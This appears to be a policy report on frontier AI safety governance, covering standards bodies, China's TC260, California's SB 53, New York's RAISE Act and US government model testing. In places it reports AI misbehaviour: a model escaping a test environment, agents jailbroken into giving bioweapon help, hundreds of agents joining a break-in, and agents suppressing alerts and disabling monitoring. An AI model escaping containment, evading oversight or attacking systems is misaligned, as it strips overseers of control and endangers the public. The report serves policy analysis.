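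The organisation also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Suppose one developer decides to let its model answer detailed questions about growing viruses and another decides not to. An auditor can check whether each company followed its own procedure, whether someone with authority approved the decision and whether anyone reviews it, and both companies can pass. The certificate has some value because a careless company would probably fail, but a careful company with a very high tolerance for risk would probably pass.

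ISO/IEC 23894, the companion standard on risk, gives organisations the same freedom. INCITS has adopted it as an American standard, and according to ANSI's catalogue entry, any organisation can adapt the guidance to its own circumstances. The standard contains no list of dangerous capabilities because the same text has to serve a hospital, a bank and a frontier developer.

Developers' frameworks, by contrast, contain concrete mechanisms such as capability thresholds, a list of frontier risks fixed in advance and events that trigger new tests, according to *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025). The paper, whose contributors include people from the Standards Council of Canada and the AI Standards Lab, explores how the frameworks and international risk standards could reinforce each other. INCITS 594 could combine the developers' thresholds with the committees' auditable procedures. It could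 also become another management standard with frontier vocabulary, which is a real possibility because the Denver speakers stressed fitting AI into organisations' existing governance systems.

General standards do help countries that could not write their own. In October 2026 the standards authority of Eswatini, a country of little more than a million people, opened a centre to assess and certify AI systems, drawing on ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894. These standards gave the centre a starting point, but it has to find the tests itself. allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* reports that certification will have to wait for validated assessment methods, qualified staff and accreditation.

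### Appia and evidence that passes down the supply chain

On 17 June 2026, a day after ANSI's call for participants, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced the Appia Foundation, a project aimed at this gap between standards and tests. The Linux Foundation is a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects. Appia will write free, public specifications that turn international standards into criteria an assessor can apply.

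Three of the 13 initial members, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, develop frontier models. Six design or make electronics and industrial equipment: Siemens, Schneider Electric, Omron, Mitsubishi Electric, Ericsson and Arm. The rest are Mastercard and three firms that help others test, insure or document their AI (Nemko, Armilla AI and Naaia). Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and xAI were not initial members. Absence need not mean opposition, since Anthropic belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and one of its employees spoke at the Denver summit. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, however, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

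Appia's specifications have two layers, one containing requirements and guidance and the other helping assessors check them. Both layers are modular, so a company applies only the modules that match its role. For example, if a bank bought a loan-screening tool that a software firm had built on a Google model, Google would show that the model meets the modules for models, and the software firm would do the same for its application. The bank would receive both sets of evidence and would only have to assess its own use of the tool. Without such a system, each buyer has to question every supplier from the beginning.

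Reusing evidence saves money, but if Google's assessor missed a fault, every company further down the chain would rely on the mistaken result. A test may also be weak evidence about a new use, since a model that handles English loan applications fairly could treat applicants who write in another language differently. The modules will have to state precisely what each piece of evidence covers. Insurers have an interest in getting this right, and Armilla AI, which insures AI risks, joined because shared criteria would help underwriters set prices.

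Appia's role in frontier safety is less clear. Its executive director, Craig Shank, introduced it with examples of AI that makes decisions about loans, school places and jobs. OpenAI hopes it will also turn frontier developers' practices into open specifications. But Appia plans to build on international standards and established frameworks. The international standards set no limit on dangerous capabilities, so any limit would have to come from the frameworks, which the developers wrote.

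Appia's members may also gain a shorter route to an international standard. Appia's host within the Linux Foundation, the Joint Development Foundation, can submit finished specifications to ISO and the IEC for a faster vote. OpenChain, a specification for managing open-source licences, became an ISO/IEC standard this way in 2020. Countries vote on these specifications but have little part in writing them.

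### China's TC260 and the regulator behind it

National Technical Committee 260, or TC260, writes China's cybersecurity standards. It belongs to the state's standards administration, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, guides its work on AI. In September 2026 it published the third version of its main AI document in three years. The preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says the committee brought together specialist institutions, research institutes and companies to write it under the CAC's guidance. Companies help with drafting in America too, but here the regulator was involved from the start. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reported that the Chinese government had issued the framework at the opening of a national cybersecurity week in Jinan.

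The framework divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise in its use, and wider effects on society. It sets out responses to each, and its appendices cover how to grade risks and manage agents. Although TC260 calls innovation the first priority, some of the framework's concerns are similar to those at Anthropic and OpenAI. The 2024 version stated that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2026 preface adds that AI has shown signs of speeding up its own improvement, and that people should watch whether its pace and direction will escape human control.

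ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) describes the framework as a set of recommendations, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal. China's binding rules come from other documents, some of which depend on TC260's technical work. Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the CAC. TC260 wrote the assessment criteria in 2024, and they later became a national standard. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and when assessors sample 1,000 of them, at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The standard is formally voluntary, but a company that wants to register has good reason to follow it.

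This gives China a numerical pass mark that a regulator can use to keep a product off the market, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks lack. The test mostly concerns content, so a model could pass while being able to help an expert design a weapon. Its list of risks begins with political offences such as undermining the state and goes on to discrimination, commercial violations and breaches of privacy.

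The regulator can delay products. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Chinese companies held back chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished its rules. Officials are now extending the system to newer risks. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry told developers of agents to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, expects to be the first in the world. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led project to build a common safety test for models, covering problems such as data leaks and false answers.

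The companies' own promises are weaker. In December 2024, 17 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance linked to the industry ministry. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour and be more open about the results. Three Chinese companies, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed the Seoul commitments, but none of them had a framework among the twelve published ones that METR compared a year and a half later. According to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*, DeepSeek tests its models during development and advises users to require human approval for an agent's important actions, Alibaba publishes principles, and Tencent has a framework covering data, algorithms and operations. As Mint describes them, none of these measures commits a company to hold back a model that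 reaches a stated level of ability.

Recent failures suggest that state oversight has not filled this gap. The Chinese developer Moonshot opened a review after researchers got its Kimi agents to explain how to carry out assassinations and make biological weapons. In August its Kimi K3 model got around the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. American models have escaped tests too, so the second incident is weak evidence about China in particular. The first is stronger evidence, because American developers' frameworks treat help with biological weapons as the most urgent danger. Chinese developers also tend to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A standard for companies that run chatbots has little effect on such a model once other people have downloaded it.

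China also wants to write international standards. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), citing the state market regulator, lists 29 general standards and 49 for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing. The regulator also claims that China made the first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI, a guideline that China developed with several other countries. The total reflects how much staff time China devotes to international committees, but it is a poor measure of work on frontier safety because most of the standards concern applications. The American government has a similar ambition, and slides from NIST (2026) include the aim of making the United States "a pre-eminent force" in AI standards. SC 42 is one of the few places where experts from both countries work on the same texts, so a frontier standard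 approved there would have a better claim to be international than anything INCITS or TC260 could write alone.

### Slow committees and impatient developers

The best argument for committees is that they give outsiders a right to be heard. Under ANSI's rules, anyone can comment on a draft and the committee has to consider the comment, while critics of Anthropic's or OpenAI's framework have no such right. Committees also make rules compatible. If American, European and Chinese authorities accepted the same test, a developer would run it once, and governments could compare the results. ANSI (2025) adds that sound standards and conformity assessment can help manage the risks without hampering private innovation, though ANSI has an interest in promoting the system it runs.

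Speed is the formal committees' weakest point, since ISO normally allows up to three years for a new standard. Government agencies can move faster when they do not need a formal vote. NIST's testing centre, now called CAISSI, held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. By October it had published ten voluntary practices for incident response with two security agencies, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. A consortium task group gave the agencies feedback, but they did not need its agreement.

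Committees usually deal with fast change by writing in general terms, and the Denver speakers discussed how to choose a level of abstraction that would last. General wording lasts because it leaves more undecided. An instruction to "set a threshold for biological risk" will still make sense in 2030, but it could not stop a release. A rule that names a test and a pass mark could, though it may be out of date in a year. A committee could put the procedure in a stable standard and the tests and pass marks in a technical annex that a smaller group updates every few months. That group would hold most of the power, so it would need the strictest rules on balanced membership.

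Large firms would probably dominate such a group. They have the staff, the unreleased models and the test results, and a committee without them might write requirements that nobody could apply. Their influence is harder to justify when the committee considers how much risk the public should bear, because an engineer at Microsoft has no more authority on that question than anyone else. The Frontier Model Forum itself accepts that deciding which trade-offs between risk and benefit are acceptable requires public discussion and a wide range of participants. So far the formal committees offer a place for that discussion but little funding to help people take part.

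Meanwhile, the largest developers are preparing a faster alternative. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body modelled on the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. The companies want to launch it without government oversight by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its planned tasks include setting standards for reporting incidents and qualifying auditors, according to Li's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of assessments, and some people in the industry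 fear that the body will become a barrier to competitors. Chinese state media had already attacked a separate call for coordination, in which Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk urged more moderate development of frontier AI. A China Daily editorial compared cooperation among their three companies to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

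Unless SAFA adopts ANSI's procedures, an excluded competitor or a worried citizen will have no right to a reply or an appeal. SAFA could still shape the formal standard, because if three leading developers agree on thresholds and tests while INCITS is still drafting, their text will be the committee's obvious starting point.

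## California's SB 53: a law that binds developers to standards they write

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, while INCITS is still drafting its frontier standard and SAFA has not yet opened. After a stricter bill failed, the legislature settled on requiring developers to publish and follow their own frameworks.

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million, and some cheaper models made by further training existing ones. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, including its copies and lightly modified versions. Developers would also have had to hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Companies that rent out large computing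 clusters would have had to verify their customers' identities. European legislators never considered a compulsory shutdown switch or duties for computing providers. Experts told CSIS that even Europe's firm supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

The legislature passed SB 1047, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the technology industry. Newsom himself complained that the bill applied strict standards to large models whether or not they were used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions, according to Liberal.gr's *Οι νομοθέτες της Καλιφόρνια ψήφισαν νομοσχέδιο για την ασφάλεια της ΑΙ*, a Greek report based on TechCrunch. In his veto message, quoted in an analysis by the California Assembly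 Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), he agreed that penalties for bad actors must be "clear and enforceable" but wanted any law to rest on an empirical study of where AI was heading.

Newsom then convened a group of experts to provide that study. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which they published in June 2025, took no side on any bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies use their own expertise to manage risks and others have the means to check them. According to the *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, those means included third-party assessments, whistleblower protections and an incident reporting system.

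### How much of the checking survived

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, was meant to turn the report into law. The July 2025 draft would have made companies publish risk assessments for models that they used only internally, which no major developer was doing at the time, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank. That month, legislators also added a requirement that companies hire an outside evaluator.

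By September the bill was weaker on both points. Large developers now send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their internal-use assessments. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators took part in testing a model, but they don't have to use any. Legislators also dropped a clause that would have let the attorney general propose extending the law to smaller developers.

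*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that met federal or European standards as complying with state rules. Mint's *OpenAI accused of using intimidation tactics* reports that Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the non-profit Encode, accused OpenAI of trying to dilute the duty to publish frameworks and model reports, while an OpenAI executive wrote that the company had "worked to improve" the bill. The final text includes a narrow version of OpenAI's request, letting developers follow designated federal guidance instead of the state's rules on reporting incidents.

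Anthropic supported the bill in September 2025. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the company preferred a federal law but thought AI was advancing too fast to wait for one, and that it liked that the bill relied on disclosure instead of prescribing technical measures. Anthropic had published its own framework two years earlier, so the law would have required little new work from it and would have bound competitors that had published nothing.

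### What the statute requires

Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. Any developer above the law's computing threshold must publish basic information about each new model and report serious incidents. The heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, those that also exceed its revenue threshold.

A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, which California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists:

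- using national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices
- setting and assessing thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- applying safeguards when a model crosses them
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering
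- identifying and responding to serious incidents
- making sure that staff carry out the framework
- managing the risks of internal use, including a model that gets around oversight

The item on standards requires a developer to describe its approach to them, but not to adopt any. A developer could probably comply by writing that it reviews ISO's publications every year and uses those it finds helpful. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. The clause also lists industry-consensus best practices alongside formal standards, so a developer could cite a Frontier Model Forum report as readily as an ISO text. INCITS 594 will get no priority when it is published. But if a developer writes in its framework that it follows INCITS 594, departing from that voluntary standard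 could violate state law.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer may include the summary in the technical document that companies usually publish with a model.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Tampering with a model's weights, stealing them or losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is hurt. Actual harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. If thieves copied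 a model's weights but had not yet harmed anyone, California would not require a report. Signatories to the EU code have five days to report the same theft, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies.

The law also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a senior colleague about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation. Other employees in California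 rely on the state's general labour law, which protects anyone who reports a breach of a statute.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Violations include missing or non-compliant documents, late incident reports, false statements about risk and a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

### What a developer still decides

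The developer chooses its thresholds, tests and safeguards, and whether to invite outsiders. It may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, as long as it explains the redactions where it can and keeps the full text for five years. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve the justification.

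Once a developer publishes its standards, they become legal duties, so specific promises carry more legal risk than vague ones. Suppose one developer promises that at least 20 outside biologists will test every new model, and another promises "appropriate evaluations". The attorney general could count the biologists to prove that the first company broke its promise. To prove a breach by the second, the attorney general would need experts to testify about what was appropriate, and the company would bring its own. The statute penalises a developer that leaves out one of the ten subjects, but it does not say how much detail each one needs.

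### If a developer skips a test it promised

A large developer might state in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model before release. After a competitor announces a launch, the developer might then release a new model without that test.

On the day of release, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part. Admitting that the biologists never saw the model would give the public evidence of a violation, while claiming that they did the work would be a false statement and a further violation. The developer's lawyers may therefore prefer a summary that mentions little more than "extensive testing".

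Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. In this example, the most likely whistleblower is a member of the testing team, whom the law protects well.

The attorney general could subpoena the company's records and sue. If the court imposed the maximum fine for both the skipped test and a false statement about it, the company would pay $2 million. That is 0.4 percent of $500 million, the yearly revenue above which a developer counts as large. A court might find more violations, because the statute does not say how to count them. Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is at least €15 million.

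SB 53 does not expressly let a court order the developer to withdraw the model or run the test. To get such an order, the attorney general would probably turn to California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices and allows injunctions. SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact, so he could argue that skipping the test was an unlawful practice and ask the court to order the developer to run it.

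The company could also easily have changed its framework before the launch to say that outside biologists will test models "where appropriate", and published the new text and a justification within 30 days. Critics would have noticed, but the company might not have broken the law. The statute does not specify whether the old text binds a developer until the new one is published, so a court could still find a breach if a developer changed its framework the night before a launch.

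### The first year

The closest real case to this example began in September 2026, when the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, and that the group said it had not done so. *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (Capital, 2026), a Romanian account of the dispute, reports that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework provides for a risk level from one to three for each of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project found no such levels for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

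OpenAI rejected the accusation and said it complied with the law. It had assessed the models under its other document, the Preparedness Framework. This is a reasonable defence for cyberattacks and biological weapons, which both documents cover, but a weaker one for loss of control, which has no separate category in the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project could make the complaint only because OpenAI had published something specific enough to check. The law therefore gave outsiders a standard to hold the company to, but it also gave other developers a reason to promise less.

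California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI had tested its models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His office had opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, as the California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days, and that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times.

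Bonta sued under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, not under SB 53. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) says the state wants injunctions, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. But the older laws let Bonta ask a judge to change how OpenAI works, which probably matters more to the state than a fine. They also don't require him to show that OpenAI broke a promise in its framework. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

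The break-in also shows how narrow SB 53's definition of an incident is. Nobody reported a death or injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so OpenAI may have had no duty under SB 53 to report it. The agents that later suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring inside OpenAI come closer to the definition, but only if they used deception and materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The public cannot find out whether OpenAI reported them, because the law exempts incident reports from public-records requests. The Office of Emergency Services will start publishing anonymised annual summaries in 2027. Early in 2026, with the law already in force, the office was still giving developers temporary contact details because its official reporting system was not ready, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*.

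The fullest study of how to put the law into practice is *Trust but Verify* (2026), which a group led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment published on 10 November. Singer and colleagues support the law's approach as a first step toward better evidence about AI risks. They write that California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be, which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports, and they warn that early choices will shape the system for years. They also want California to become better able to evaluate models and to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. More than a year after Newsom signed the bill, the state's means of verification were therefore still largely undeveloped.

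The study's list of contributors suggests how small the field is. One writer has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports, and another has joined Anthropic, one of the developers that file them. A member of the advisory group now works at OpenAI.

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on who may audit AI systems, though neither requires developers to hire an auditor. He then convened an expert group to recommend ways to strengthen the state's existing AI safety laws, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026).

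### New York moves toward California

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter law. The version legislators passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, and some smaller models that were "distilled", or trained to imitate a larger one. It also required an annual independent audit, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*.

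New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on condition that legislators amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, and no longer requires an audit. IAPP's *The new frontier* calls this a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other states follow California's rules.

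New York's law still differs from California's in several ways. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a repeat violation can cost them $3 million. Large developers must register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), that office and a new research centre at Binghamton University will review companies' frameworks, and the centre will also evaluate advanced AI systems independently. The office can also issue regulations, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). If those regulations can specify how detailed a framework must be, New York could settle a question that California's statute leaves open, without new legislation. In exchange, New York gave up the whistleblower protections in the first version of its law.

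CSIS compared six bills and found that stricter state bills failed while those close to industry practice passed. The table covers those six bills and the first version of the RAISE Act.

| Bill | Compulsory outside audit or evaluation | Usual deadline for incident reports | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Yes | 72 hours | Vetoed in 2024 |
| New York RAISE Act, first version | Yes | 72 hours | Passed, then replaced before taking effect |
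| California SB 53 | No, disclosure only | 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, final version | No, disclosure only | 72 hours | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | 15 days | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | No, disclosure only | 15 days | Pending in mid-2026 |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 | Yes | Developer decides | Pending in mid-2026 |

The pattern holds for the shutdown switch, which none of the newer bills contains. It is weaker for audits, because Illinois enacted a law that requires them. The California and New York legislatures also passed bills with compulsory audits, but California's governor vetoed the first and New York's governor negotiated the second down. Industry objections may have mattered more to governors than to legislators, though there are too few bills to be sure.

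### A floor at a height each developer chooses

Supporters of SB 53 see it as a workable minimum standard. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The law requires a developer to publish and justify changes to its promises, which it could otherwise drop quietly. Wiener thinks the law would make a good national standard, although Congress could also override it.

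Americans for Responsible Innovation doubts that SB 53 would be enough, and quotes Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough". The law is an example of something like what sociologists call legal endogeneity, since the regulated companies' own practices supplied its content. Supporters are right that every large developer now has the same duties to have a framework, report on its models and answer for false statements. But a developer that sets high thresholds and promises few tests can comply as fully as a cautious one.

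The yearly review of frameworks will give some evidence of which effect is stronger. If developers' promises become more specific, legal liability is probably not making them vaguer. If phrases such as "where appropriate" replace numbers and deadlines, the law will have made the frameworks easier to obey and less useful. Bonta could influence the outcome by suing a developer for breaking its framework, and the Midas Project has already given him a case to consider.

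## Government testing in the United States and Britain

Under SB 53, California depends mostly on what developers and their employees disclose. A government with its own testers could examine a model before release and compare the results with the developer's claims. Britain and the United States each set up an office to do this in 2023, but neither office can force a developer to hand over a model or delay a launch.

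### An American testing centre without legal powers

The American office began as the AI Safety Institute, a small unit of NIST, part of the Commerce Department. Leading developers promised President Biden's administration that they would share details of their models and follow its testing guidelines, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements that let the institute examine major new models before and after release.

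The Trump administration kept the office and in 2025 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic and OpenAI then renegotiated their agreements to fit CAISI's new directives, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. CAISI became the AI industry's main point of contact with the government. According to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, it concentrates on what it calls "demonstrable risks", such as a model helping someone develop chemical or biological weapons. It also tests foreign models.

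In early May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements, bringing the number of participating developers to five. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations. The public does not know how many of them found a serious problem or led a developer to change anything, so the total does not show how much influence the testing has had.

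The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 versions of the agreements did not provide for public transparency or include every frontier developer. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to act on CAISI's findings.

CAISI's staff are well regarded. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, formerly led OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of making models behave as their developers intend. But CAISI has little money. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the government struggles to recruit testers because they can earn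 much more at private companies.

### The White House takes control

In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director. The White House removed him four days later. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials acted after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was on poor terms with the administration at the time. Experience at a frontier developer is useful for testing frontier models, but it also creates a reasonable worry about favouritism. Christiano's post suggests that the administration did not object to such experience in general.

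Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced Burns and was in charge when CAISI announced the three new agreements in May. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website that described them and gave no explanation. CAISI kept testing, according to two people who spoke to Transformer, so the removal probably did not end the agreements.

In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked two White House officials about this in a letter that Senator Budd's office (2026) released at the end of the month. He argued that the country would need more capacity to evaluate frontier AI as more industries came to depend on it. The halt on publication did more harm than the missing web page, because CAISI cannot order a developer to fix a problem and had now lost the option of warning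 customers and other governments about it.

The administration's strongest action against a developer also came in June, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls effectively took both models off the market, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Export controls normally restrict foreigners' access to a product, but a company that serves customers online cannot easily tell foreign users from American ones, which may explain why the effect was so broad. The government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before allowing them back on the market.

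CAISI, the government's specialist in testing such models, had only a marginal part in the decision. Its staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, and they briefed Fall on its abilities. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people with access to the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials only after the controls were in place. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to restore access. Much of this account rests on unnamed sources, but it is consistent with the fact that the administration has published no technical case for the controls.

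The reason for the controls is also unclear. The Congressional Research Service mentions a model with advanced hacking abilities. Financial Express, citing the news agency UPI, attributes the restrictions to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the company's models. Depending on the motive, the government either found a way to hold back a dangerous model without a new law or used a security power to put pressure on a supplier. CAISI's test results might have helped outsiders tell which explanation was right, but CAISI could not publish them.

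After that, other developers had good reason to cooperate. The government delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which came out on 9 July. On 21 July, Google said that it had given officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Fall resigned as CAISI director that month, after three months. A department official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head, and CAISI still had no permanent leader in November.

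### Executive Order 14409

Officials were also designing a regular process for reviewing new models while they dealt with Anthropic. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after he postponed signing a similar policy for fear of weakening America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting of top AI* (2026). According to TechTarget, the final order allows the government up to 30 days of access to a new model, down from a reported 90 in the earlier draft.

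The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up the following process:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) build a classified benchmark that measures how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. They had 60 days to do it. They must consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, but NIST does not lead the work.
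2. The director of the NSA decides where the threshold for a "covered frontier model" lies, after consulting CISA and White House advisers. The agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it gives the model to other "trusted partners".
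5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, can use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before the public can use it.

The order's 30-day period runs up to a covered model's release to partners, though press reports often described it as a month before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to banks and electricity companies on 1 October, for example, it could let the government examine the model from 1 September. The public launch would come later, so the whole process could take much longer than 30 days.

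The benchmark measures only hacking ability. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would not meet the threshold unless it was also skilled at hacking, although Anthropic, OpenAI and the European code all treat biological weapons as a severe risk. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift from safety, such as whether a model follows human values, to security, such as protection against cyberattacks.

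The order does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval before release, but it leaves federal departments' existing legal powers intact, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. A developer can therefore decline the voluntary review and still face restrictions like those on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. TechTarget suggests that participation could become an unofficial requirement for companies with government contracts.

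Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, objected that developers cannot opt out of the label. The NSA assigns it using a benchmark that developers cannot "see or contest", and a company chooses only whether to hand over access, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. The label creates no duty under the order, so his objection matters most if officials later use the label for something else, such as export controls or procurement.

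The Congressional Research Service says the review could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, if narrow criteria leave out dangerous models, or if the review is too short. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models would attract hackers.

### The framework that the public cannot read

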